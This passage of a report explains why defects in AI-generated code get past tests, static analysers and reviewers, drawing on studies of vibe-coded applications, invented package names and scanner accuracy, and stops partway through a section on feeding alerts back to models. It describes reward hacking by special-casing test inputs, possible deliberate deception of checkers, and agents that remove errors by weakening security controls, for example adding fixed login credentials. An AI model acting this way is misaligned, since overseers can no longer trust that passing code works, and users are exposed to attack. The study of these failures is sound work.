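# How Errors in AI-Generated Code Get Past Tests, Static Analysers and Reviewers

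## What do tests, static analysers and reviewers check, and what do they leave unchecked?

AI-generated code is program text that a language model writes, usually in response to a request in plain language. Often the model works as a coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. Before the code is used, it usually has to pass the same checks as code written by people, which are a suite of tests, a static analyser (a tool that looks for defects in source code without running it) and review by a colleague. Sometimes a second language model reviews the code, and in a few settings a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof about it. Here, *generator* means the model or agent that writes the code, and *checker* means any person or tool that accepts or rejects it.

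Code is correct if it meets its specification, which is what the code should do, whether someone wrote that down or only intended it. For example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year has a short, public specification. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that are not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not.

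Suppose a developer asks a generator for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. The generator might produce a function that returns true for every year divisible by 4, or one that stores 2000 and 2024 in a list and returns true only for those years.

| Year | Correct answer | "Divisible by 4" | List of 2000 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (tested) | yes | yes | yes |
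| 2023 (tested) | no | no | no |
| 2024 (tested) | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | yes, wrong | no |
| 2028 | yes | yes | no, wrong |

Both functions pass all three tests but give wrong answers for different years. A fourth test on 1900 would catch only the error in the divisibility function, and a test on 2028 would catch only the error in the list.

According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the early spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel copied the mistake so that dates would carry over between the two programs. Excel handles 2100 correctly, but Microsoft has kept the 1900 error because correcting it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. Excel's treatment of 1900 is therefore wrong by the calendar but correct under a specification that requires it to match Lotus.

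### Tests

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the program's behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys where oracles come from. A formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as one. A crash is an implicit oracle, since almost any specification forbids it. Most industrial testing has no formal specification, so the oracle is very often a person who works out the expected answer by hand. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but have put far less effort into automatically deciding whether the outputs are right.

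Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which returns a verdict on some behaviours and none on the rest. They compare it with an imaginary ground truth that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. The developer's three expected answers agree with the ground truth where they apply, but they do not apply to 1900 or 2028. An oracle can also be wrong. A developer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would write down "yes" for 1900, and the correct function would fail that test and the faulty one would pass.

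More tests help, but most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of his university's computer, which multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at 2^14 a second, trying each one once would take about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but can never show that none remain.

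Testing can show the absence of bugs when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all, an exception that *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. If the specification covered only the years from 1901 to 2099, 199 tests would show whether the function was correct, provided that its answer depends only on the year. The divisibility function would pass them all and be correct, because no exceptional century year falls in that span.

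Where one can only sample, a small calculation shows how much slips through. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, consider a program that gives wrong results on a fraction ε of inputs and a suite of k inputs drawn at random. The chance that the faulty program passes the whole suite is

(1 − ε)^k

Random tests easily find errors that affect many inputs but often miss those that affect few. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, the program still has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The same formula applies to the two leap-year functions. The divisibility function is wrong for three of the 400 years from 2000 to 2399, so it has about a 93% chance of passing ten random tests and a 47% chance of passing a hundred. The list function is wrong for 95 of those years and has only a 7% chance of passing ten.

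Testers choose their inputs deliberately, and Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen test raises the odds of finding a familiar kind of bug. Anyone who remembers the century rule for leap years will test 1900 and find the error. Tests are weaker on cases that nobody thought of. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search computed the midpoint of a range in a way that overflowed on very large arrays, and the tests never used an array large enough to expose it. Ordinary tests also miss faults that appear only when two processes run at the same moment, or when the power fails between two writes to a disk, because the tests never create those conditions.

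Small miss rates also compound as a program grows. Dijkstra noted that if a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. If errors are independent, a program with a hundred components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### Static analysers

A static analyser works from the text of the program, so what it checks depends on a choice of rules rather than a choice of inputs. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for C and C++* lists the rules for those languages in CodeQL, a widely used analyser. Some concern the structure of the code, such as an assignment where the programmer probably meant a comparison, or a loop whose counter is changed in the loop body. Others concern what happens to data, such as text from an untrusted source that ends up in a database query.

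To apply a rule about data, the analyser has to trace values through the program. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, it does this by building a graph in which each node is a part of the program that carries a value, and each edge shows that a value may pass from one part to another. Plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows anything derived from that value. For example, if x came from an untrusted user and the program computes y = x + 1, y is tainted too. A security rule raises an alert when a path in the graph leads from a risky source to a risky use.

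The graph is never quite complete. The source code of library functions may be unavailable, some behaviour is determined only when the program runs, and two names can refer to the same piece of memory, so changing the value through one name also changes it for the other. Tracing values across a whole program also takes far more time than tracing them inside one function. Toolmakers therefore make compromises. Semgrep, an analyser built for speed, examines one function at a time, does not track individual elements of arrays, and comes with an explicit warning that it does not guarantee soundness.

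Neither faulty leap-year function breaks an ordinary rule, because both are short, handle no untrusted data and misuse no memory. Existing leap-year rules target a different mistake. GitHub's *Year field changed using an arithmetic operation without checking for leap year* flags code that changes the year in a date without checking the result, since adding one year to 29 February produces a date that does not exist. Microsoft documents a similar rule for its analyser. The two functions change no date, so neither rule applies, and no title in CodeQL's list for C and C++ mentions an incomplete divisibility test. Somebody could write a rule for that, but they would have to anticipate the mistake first, just as a tester has to think of 1900.

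Even a very clever analyser cannot, in general, do without such foresight. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no automatic procedure can always finish with the right answer about whether a given program has it.

The leap-year function can show why. An analyser that could determine, for every program, whether it computes leap years correctly could also determine whether any program P finishes. We would give it a function that runs P, discards the result, and then applies the Gregorian rule. This function is correct if P finishes and incorrect if P runs for ever, because then it never returns an answer. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such analyser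 can exist.

Every real analyser therefore misses some defects, flags some correct code, or sometimes reaches no answer. But the theorem is about handling all programs, and many particular programs can still be settled. A proof checker can do this because it only has to verify a proof that someone has supplied for the program being checked.

### Reviewers

A reviewer judges a change against their understanding of its purpose. Barr and colleagues call such a person a human oracle, who can draw on informal specifications, expectations, norms and knowledge of the field. Review is therefore the only check in the leap-year example that can compare the code with an intention nobody wrote down. Almost any reviewer would quickly reject the list because it works for only two years. The divisibility function is harder to reject because it looks like what a leap-year function should contain, and the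 reviewer has to remember or look up the century rule to see what is missing.

Reading the code has another advantage over running it. Dijkstra argued that a program treated as a black box can only be tested. Someone who studies the inside can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He acknowledged that this reasoning often grows too long and that bugs remain. A reviewer who doesn't have time for all the reasoning a change needs will end up trusting part of it.

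Review also differs from testing in who can alter the check. *Position* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for coding agents, distinguishes signals that an agent's harness (the software around the model) can modify, such as tests, from signals it cannot, such as human comments on a proposed change and business results. In one working setup the paper describes, the agent writes and maintains the automatic style and error rules that constrain it.

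### Counting what a checker misses

Two numbers describe how well a checker separates good code from bad. Recall is the share of truly defective programs that the checker flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly defective. Here are invented counts for a checker applied to 1,000 programs:

| | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Passed | 40 | 880 | 920 |
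| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for single behaviours. If their definitions are extended to whole programs, a sound checker has 100% recall and a complete checker has 100% precision. The three leap-year tests have zero recall on the two faulty functions.

People who rely on a checker usually want a third number, the share of passed programs that are defective. In the table, it is 40 out of 920, or about 4%. This share depends on the generator as well as the checker. If half of the 1,000 programs were defective, and the checker flagged defective and correct programs at the same rates as before, it would pass 689 programs, of which 200, or 29%, would be defective. The calculation assumes that the new defects are as easy to catch as the old ones.

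### Three sources of error

How easy errors are to catch depends on where they come from. Some errors do not depend on the checker. A generator that has learned the common mistake of treating every fourth year as a leap year will write a function that tests only for divisibility by four, whether the developer supplies three tests, thirty or none. If the checker misses the error, it is only because its inputs or rules happen not to cover it.

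Other errors reach the user because a process selected the code for passing its tests. The simplest way to do this is to generate many candidates and keep one that passes. A coding agent does something similar within a single attempt when it revises its code until the tests pass. Training can also select for passing when it uses a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer can calculate automatically, such as whether the tests pass. As Amrollahi and colleagues observe, the programs that pass a test suite include every correct program and every wrong one that happens to fit the tests, so a model that learns from passes may learn to produce either kind, and a pass is then weaker evidence that the code is correct.

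The list of 2000 and 2024 is a clear case of special-casing, where code returns the expected answers only for the known test inputs. Special-casing is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. To detect it, evaluators divide their tests into visible tests, which the generator can read or run while it works, and held-out tests, which cover the same specification but which the generator never sees. If the tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 are visible and the test for 2028 is held out, the list passes the visible tests and fails the held-out one. The divisibility function passes all four, so held-out tests can miss errors too.

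Selection can also reduce a checker's ability to find errors. A generator and a checker are *adversarially misaligned* when changes that raise the generator's score also make its errors harder for the checker to detect, whether or not this is intended. For example, if a reviewer skims and approves whatever looks familiar, training on those approvals would favour familiar-looking code, where a missing century rule is easier to overlook than in a strange list of years.

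Finally, a generator might deliberately *deceive* the checker by producing code that it represents internally as wrong and shaping it to be accepted. The same program, such as a one-line divisibility test, can come from ignorance, selection or deceit, and its text doesn't show which. To establish deceit, an investigator needs evidence about the generator's internal state or its conduct across many situations, whereas indifferent and selected errors show up in counts of passes and failures. The following sections deal mostly with indifferent and selected errors.

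## Are the defects in AI-generated code new to the tools?

Static analysers use rules written for known mistakes, and until recently nearly all of those mistakes came from human programmers. The existing rules should work about as well on AI-generated code if models make the same mistakes, but if they make different ones, a clean report may mean only that no rule covers them.

A defect can be new in three senses. One is that no rule exists for its class at all. Suppose a model begins a program with this line, where the name is a placeholder for a package that nobody has published:

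```python
import invented_package
```

The line is valid Python and has the same form as an import of a real package.

A defect can also belong to a familiar class but turn up in an unfamiliar form or place. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly deployed web applications that coding agents had written almost entirely. One of them stored users' access tokens in the browser after passing them through a function much like this:

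```javascript
function encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text)
}
```

The call to `btoa` converts text to Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Leaving credentials unprotected is an old mistake, but a rule that flags weak ciphers will miss this case because Base64 isn't a cipher, and a reviewer who sees the word "encrypt" may stop reading there. Defects can also appear in unfamiliar places. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the packaging configuration was at fault and every line of application code was fine. Agents now often write such settings too. In vibe coding, a user describes an application in plain language and accepts what the agent produces, including build scripts and packaging rules, with little inspection.

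Finally, some defects exist only because a process fitted the code to a check. The special-cased leap-year function is an example:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

Deng and colleagues found something close to it in deployed software. They trace 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their audit to repairs that removed a visible error by weakening a security control. In one application, the login service returned an error, and the agent worked around it by adding a second way to log in with fixed credentials. The only check on this code was whether the application seemed to work.

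### What the bug taxonomies found

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 peer-reviewed studies, 71 from a first search that ran to April 2025 and 55 from a follow-up that ran to June 2026. It excludes preprints and studies mainly about security, which other reviews cover. It sorts bugs into six categories: functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing; stability bugs, which affect reliability, speed or ease of maintenance; syntax bugs; system bugs, such as misuse of memory; bugs in test code; and bugs too vague to classify. Functional and stability bugs appeared most often.

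Gao and colleagues based their taxonomy on Orthogonal Defect Classification, a general scheme for software defects that predates language models. Fifteen of the taxonomy's eighteen entries match a defect type in that scheme. The other three are maintainability bugs, test bugs and unspecified bugs, all of which people also produce. One of the survey's examples is a generated smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement on a blockchain) that treated every amount as Ether, although the lease it implemented gave them in dollars. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, which would be hard for an analyser to detect without the lease.

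However, the way the taxonomy was built makes it weak evidence that AI tools introduce no new kinds of bug. Gao and colleagues sorted bugs by symptom because the studies rarely reported causes specific to AI. A call to a function that a model invented therefore goes in the same category as a call to a function whose name a programmer misremembered. The studies also relied on established ways of finding bugs: 39% ran the code, 35% used static analysis and 28% inspected the code by hand. A static analyser finds only bugs that its rules already describe.

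Earlier work had a similar bias towards known mistakes. In an early study cited by Gao and colleagues, Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot prompts aimed at known weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code it generated. Jesse and colleagues looked for small human bugs that could be fixed by changing one statement, such as swapped arguments. Tambon and colleagues then built a bug classification specifically for AI-generated code and surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bugs easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which resemble the mistakes that developers make.

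For *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) wrote 84 prompts based on the C and C++ entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of known weakness types, and ran three rule-based tools on the code that ten models produced. This design can measure how often models repeat listed weaknesses, but it is unlikely to find a type that isn't on the list.

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) applied about 550 rules from the analyser SonarQube to Java code that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks. They work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. For every model, roughly 90–93% of the findings were code smells (signs of poor structure rather than outright errors), 5–8% were bugs and about 2% were vulnerabilities. Sabra and colleagues take the similar proportions as a sign that the models share weaknesses. The similarity could also come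 from the rules, since they applied the same ones to every model and had no human-written code for comparison.

### Human-written and machine-written code compared

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new security findings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone. The findings included path traversal, where a request reaches files outside the intended folder, and SQL injection, where untrusted text becomes part of a database command. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of work people give agents, because code that handles web requests is more likely to trigger Semgrep's security rules than code that only calculates.

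The nearest guide to the mix of defect classes is a comparison by Deng and colleagues with figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of web application risks. They ranked each class by the share of applications that contained it.

| Class of vulnerability | Rank in vibe-coded applications | Rank in OWASP's data |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 1 | 4 |
| Injection | 2 | 5 |
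| Authentication failures | 3 | 8 |
| Security logging failures | 6 | 2 |
| Supply chain failures | 7 | 1 |

Relative to other classes of vulnerability, then, vibe-coded applications seem more prone to errors in access control and in handling untrusted input, and less prone to logging and supply chain failures. Deng and colleagues caution that the two datasets differ in scope and detection methods, so the ranks are only a rough signal. OWASP's figures also cover applications in general, not just code known to be human-written.

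### Invented packages

The clearest new class of defect is the invented package. When a model writes code that needs a package, it sometimes names one that does not exist. Most programs depend on packages that other people publish in public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

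Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in a study presented at USENIX Security 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open-source models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reused their prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, was 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, but the best commercial models had hardly improved since 2024.

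Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented because a Python package can have a different name from the module that programmers import from it. Correcting this, along with smaller fixes, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Invented package names are dangerous because they recur. If a model invented a name only once, an attacker would have no way to guess which name to register, and the installation would fail. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all references to invented packages. An attacker can therefore question the models, note which names recur, publish a malicious package under one of them and wait for a developer to install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. A single registration could reach users of several companies'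 models. Outsiders cannot register every name, however, because four of the 104 belong to a part of npm that one organisation controls, and PyPI prohibits some others.

Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of these 2,282 names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

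A scanner that reads only the source code cannot detect an invented package, because the import line doesn't show whether the package exists. That depends on the registry, which can change while the file stays the same. If an attacker registers the invented name, an installation that used to fail harmlessly can fetch the attacker's code.

A tool that looks up each name will catch packages that do not exist, but a package's existence is weak evidence that it is legitimate. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the invented names that their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A simple lookup would have passed them, so they added a classifier that uses features of the name and its registry record. In the terms of the previous section, the registry is an unsound oracle,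 and an attacker can make it less sound by registering more names.

These rates describe single responses. An agent that runs its code will often see the installation fail and correct the mistake, as it will with other inventions that break a program. This may explain why Gao and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the most common bugs to hallucination, while Deng and colleagues trace only 13 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to it. The inventions that reach users are those that cause no visible failure. In one deployed application, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. Error handling hid the failure, and the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption.

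### Code that is missing

Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not, was the largest class in the audit by Deng and colleagues. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. In many cases the fault was a check that nobody had written. Here is a simplified version of one example:

```javascript
app.use('/new', validateApiKey, newRoutes)
app.post('/old', handler)
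```

Neither line is wrong by itself, but the code requires a valid key for every address under `/new` while letting anyone call `/old`. In the real application, the agent added the key check for a new group of addresses and left 11 existing ones open.

A static analyser can look for SQL injection by tracing data through the code, but a missing permission check leaves no path to trace. Flagging it requires information about which addresses should be private, which is only in the specification. An address that serves medical records needs a check and one that serves a public price list doesn't, yet the code for the two can be almost identical. An analyser can sometimes use the surrounding code as a clue, such as when a few addresses are unprotected among many protected ones, but this fails if the agent left out the check everywhere.

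Other omissions are easier to find. One application in the audit wrote text from an outside source into a web page without first neutralising any code it might contain. Taint tracking can catch this because the data follows a path through the program, and a rule can require a cleaning step along that path. Another application had a login route that let users in without checking their password, with a comment beside it about adding the check later. A search for comments marking unfinished work would have found it.

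Deng and colleagues attribute 658 of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) to what they call hidden security rules, requirements that safe code must meet but that the user never stated. One example is hashing passwords before storing them. Leaving out such a step usually changes nothing the user can see, so trying out the application does not reveal the omission. A data-flow rule could catch some of these omissions, but recognising others requires knowing who should have access.

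The models often had the knowledge they needed. Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the original situations and asked agents to build the same features again. With a short prompt, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra broke the hidden rule in 16 of 66 runs. When the prompt also asked for production-ready code, this fell to 4 of 66. A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 24, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. Across all types of vulnerability and all set-ups tested, the agent reintroduced the flaw in 434 runs, and in 90 of those it acknowledged the risk in its working notes.

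### Old weaknesses in greater volume?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that AI tools mostly produce old weaknesses faster. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama, argues that people have always written vulnerable code and that only the speed has changed. Much of the evidence on classes of vulnerability supports this view. Every vulnerability in the audit by Deng and colleagues fits one of OWASP's ten categories. Even slopsquatting is based on an older trick, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages, and 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names are a single edit away from a real one.

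The fit with OWASP's categories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had to assign each vulnerability to one of them, and categories such as "insecure design" are broad enough to hold almost anything. The sceptic is probably right that few classes of defect are new. More importantly, though, that is a poor reason to expect existing tools to catch the defects, because a familiar class can still be hard to detect. Missing authorisation, for example, is an old weakness, but an analyser still cannot distinguish a forgotten check from a deliberately public page.

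The claim about volume is harder to test. *SWE-chat*'s figures support it for one analyser's findings. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts vulnerabilities that reached released software. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

According to its description of its method, Vibe Security Radar starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and uses the version history to find the commit that introduced it. It then searches that commit for signatures of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author, and has a language model judge whether the commit caused the vulnerability. The history can point to the wrong commit, and the model can misjudge borderline cases. The method also misses code from tools that leave no signature, closed-source software and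 vulnerabilities without a public fix. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the project could not count most of them, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and warned against reading it as a ratio. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Much of OpenClaw appears to be vibe-coded, but most of the signatures are gone, so the project could confirm only about 20 cases. The count also depends heavily on which tools leave signatures and which projects attract scrutiny. Of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's front page, eight carried Claude Code's signature and five concerned OpenClaw.

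Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could be due to more AI-written code, more signatures or closer attention to a few projects. The public data still ended on 24 March when Panorama's article appeared, some time after mid-July.

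## How much do static analysers miss, and does satisfying them make code safer?

Counts of static analyser findings, such as *SWE-chat*'s security findings per 1,000 lines, leave out insecure code that the analyser passed and include secure code that it flagged by mistake. To measure either error, researchers need a second judgement of each program, independent of the analyser. Two studies from 2026 obtained such judgements, and one also tested whether generating code to satisfy the analyser makes it safer.

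### Patterns and data flow

Most of this research uses three analysers. Bandit, which reads only Python, parses a program into a tree of its parts and runs a set of security checks over the tree. Semgrep compares the code with rules written in much the same form as the code they match. Both mainly look for dangerous patterns, such as the call to `eval` in this function:

```python
def calculate(formula):
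    return eval(formula)
```

`eval(formula)` runs whatever Python expression `formula` contains. If `formula` comes from a visitor to a website, the visitor can run code on the server, and an alert is justified. If it comes from a list that the developer wrote, the alert is a false alarm. A simple pattern rule flags the call in both cases. CodeQL's data-flow analysis can in principle distinguish the two, but it relies on lists of which functions bring in untrusted data and which ones are dangerous to pass it to. Gaps in those lists cause both misses and false alarms.

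Pattern rules therefore suit weaknesses visible in one place, such as an outdated cipher or unsafe parser, while data-flow analysis suits those that depend on where a value came from. Neither helps much with missing permission checks like those in the vibe-coded applications. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a study in which three coding agents built applications in a series of changes. Many of the vulnerabilities were flaws in logic or authorisation, and pattern-based scanners missed them.

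### How many insecure programs do analysers flag?

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on Python code from three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They used three benchmarks, each with its own oracle for security:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 short tasks aimed at common weaknesses. Each comes with one set of tests for function and another for security.
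- BaxBench asks for the server side of a web application. Its oracle starts the server and attacks it. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 of its tasks.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, all chosen because Bandit or Semgrep had raised an alert on a model's solution. A language model judges whether each program works and whether anyone could exploit it.

The recall and precision figures cover only functional programs. On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of these programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged only 4.2–5.6% of the insecure programs, so even perfect fixes to every flagged program would have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unchanged.

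On RiskyPy, Bandit and Semgrep had recall of 80.0–93.8%. High recall was likely, since the benchmark consists of tasks that trigger alerts, but it was nearly worthless because the analysers did little better than flagging every program. Flagging every program would give 100% recall and precision equal to the base rate, the share of programs that are insecure. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 75.5–89.6% of functional programs, and their precision of 47.6–61.2% was barely above the base rate of 45.5–58.0%.

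The results for DeepSeek show how little an alert, or the lack of one, revealed. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Functional programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Insecure among flagged | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 27.3% |

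On BaxBench, attacks succeeded slightly less often against flagged applications than against unflagged ones. On SecEvalPlus, a clean report left the chance that a program was insecure almost unchanged. A clean report lowered that chance on RiskyPy, but only 22 of the 211 programs got one. The counts also pool three runs of the same tasks, so they represent fewer independent cases than the totals suggest.

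RiskyPy's figures depend on how strictly its judge defines "secure", and a stricter judge would have found a higher base rate of insecure programs. To check the judge, two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled the same 50 programs. They agreed on only 33 (66%), with one calling 30 programs secure and the other only 17. The judge's labels matched theirs on 74% and 72% of the programs, and on 85% of those where the engineers agreed. SecEvalPlus and BaxBench avoid this problem because their oracles run the code, though their tests and attacks can also miss vulnerabilities.

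Recall measured against human labels fell between these extremes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code. Each task invited one weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for the weakness its task invited, and a second independently checked 108 of the samples. The two reviewers agreed closely, probably because looking for a single known weakness is easier than judging a whole program.

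The reviewers found that 61% of the samples were secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%, but Semgrep's verdicts matched the reviewers' on only 65% of the samples, and CodeQL's on 61%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' because its missed vulnerabilities and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Its recall was 54% and its precision 52%, which implies that it missed about 190 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones.

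Agreement of 61% is poor, because a tool that labelled every sample secure would have matched it. CodeQL may have done somewhat better, since its recall of 34% and precision of 67% imply agreement of about 68%. Semgrep's figures imply about 63%. The reported numbers are therefore slightly inconsistent and a weak basis for ranking the two tools. Of the samples that both tools flagged, 76% were vulnerable, but these made up only 30% of all the vulnerable samples.

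In one example from Firouzi and Ghafari, the code was meant to redirect users only to addresses on an approved site. It checked each address against a text pattern, but a crafted address could match the pattern and still lead somewhere else. Neither analyser flagged the code, and GPT-4o often offered it as secure. When the reviewers mentioned the type of attack, the model found the weakness and fixed it.

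Static analysers also have low recall on human-written code. Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), ran three of them on several hundred known bugs from Java projects, and the tools missed the large majority. The bugs were mostly ordinary ones rather than vulnerabilities, and the analysers have changed since, so the result can't show whether AI-generated code is harder or easier to analyse. A fair comparison would run the same tools on human and machine solutions to the same tasks and check both sets with an independent oracle.

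### When the scanner is the only judge

Many studies have no independent way to check what static analysers report. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation that appeared in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

The security company Veracode takes the same approach on a larger scale. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode gave models 80 tasks in four programming languages, designed around four types of flaw, and ran its own scanner on the results. It has now tested more than 150 models this way. Across all models and tasks, 55% of the programs passed, and Veracode concludes that the models introduced a known flaw in the other 45%.

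The share of programs that a scanner flags depends on the share that are really vulnerable (v), the scanner's recall (r), and the share of secure programs it flags by mistake (f).

flagged share = v × r + (1 − v) × f

Veracode's test measures only the left-hand side, and very different values on the right can produce the same result:

| Truly vulnerable (v) | Recall (r) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (f) | Flagged |
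|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| 60% | 65% | 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 45% |

These values are invented but not extreme. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep's recall was 54%, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the secure samples. Running Veracode's scanner on more programs would make the 45% more precise but wouldn't show which row is closest to the truth. To find that out, somebody has to judge a sample of programs by other means, including some that the scanner passed.

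Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model faced the same tasks and the same scanner. Veracode reports that the pass rate has stayed near 55% for two years, while the share of code with valid syntax has risen above 95%. If the scanner's error rates stayed constant as the models' coding style changed, security has stagnated. OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning were an exception, passing 70–72% of the time.

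Comparisons between types of flaw are less reliable. The pass rate was 82% for SQL injection but only 13% for log injection, where untrusted text can forge entries in a program's records. Veracode attributes the gap to models being bad at following data through a program. But the scanner may also be stricter about logs than about databases, and its output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

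Manually reviewing scanners' alerts removes false alarms but cannot recover vulnerabilities the scanners missed. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study of 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. The researchers ran several scanners, checked the alerts by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. They then asked newer models to find those 56, and GPT-5, for example, found 44. Because scanners had already detected all 56, the models may do better or worse on vulnerabilities that scanners miss.

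An analyser may also report nothing because it has no suitable rule. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), the CodeQL queries found no instance of six of the twelve weakness types under study, which included SQL injection and missing authentication. Three of the six had no query at all. Morkonda and colleagues noticed the gap and asked GPT-4o to look for these six types instead. But GPT-4o's recall was also unknown, and it was one of the seven generators they were evaluating.

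### What happens when the generator sees the alerts

Showing the alerts to the generator and asking it to fix them might still make code safer. Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. In the two methods they designed, Semgrep runs after each new line of code. When it raises an alert, the software around the model deletes the code back to a point before the flagged line, and the model tries again. One method, Comment, adds the analyser's message to the code as a comment, and the other, Steering, adds it to the prompt with advice on how to fix the problem.

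They also tested FDSP, an older method in which the model writes the whole program, reads the analyser's report, and proposes and refines repairs until the alerts stop or it runs out of attempts. One version used Bandit and another Semgrep. As a control, they used Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code without an analyser.

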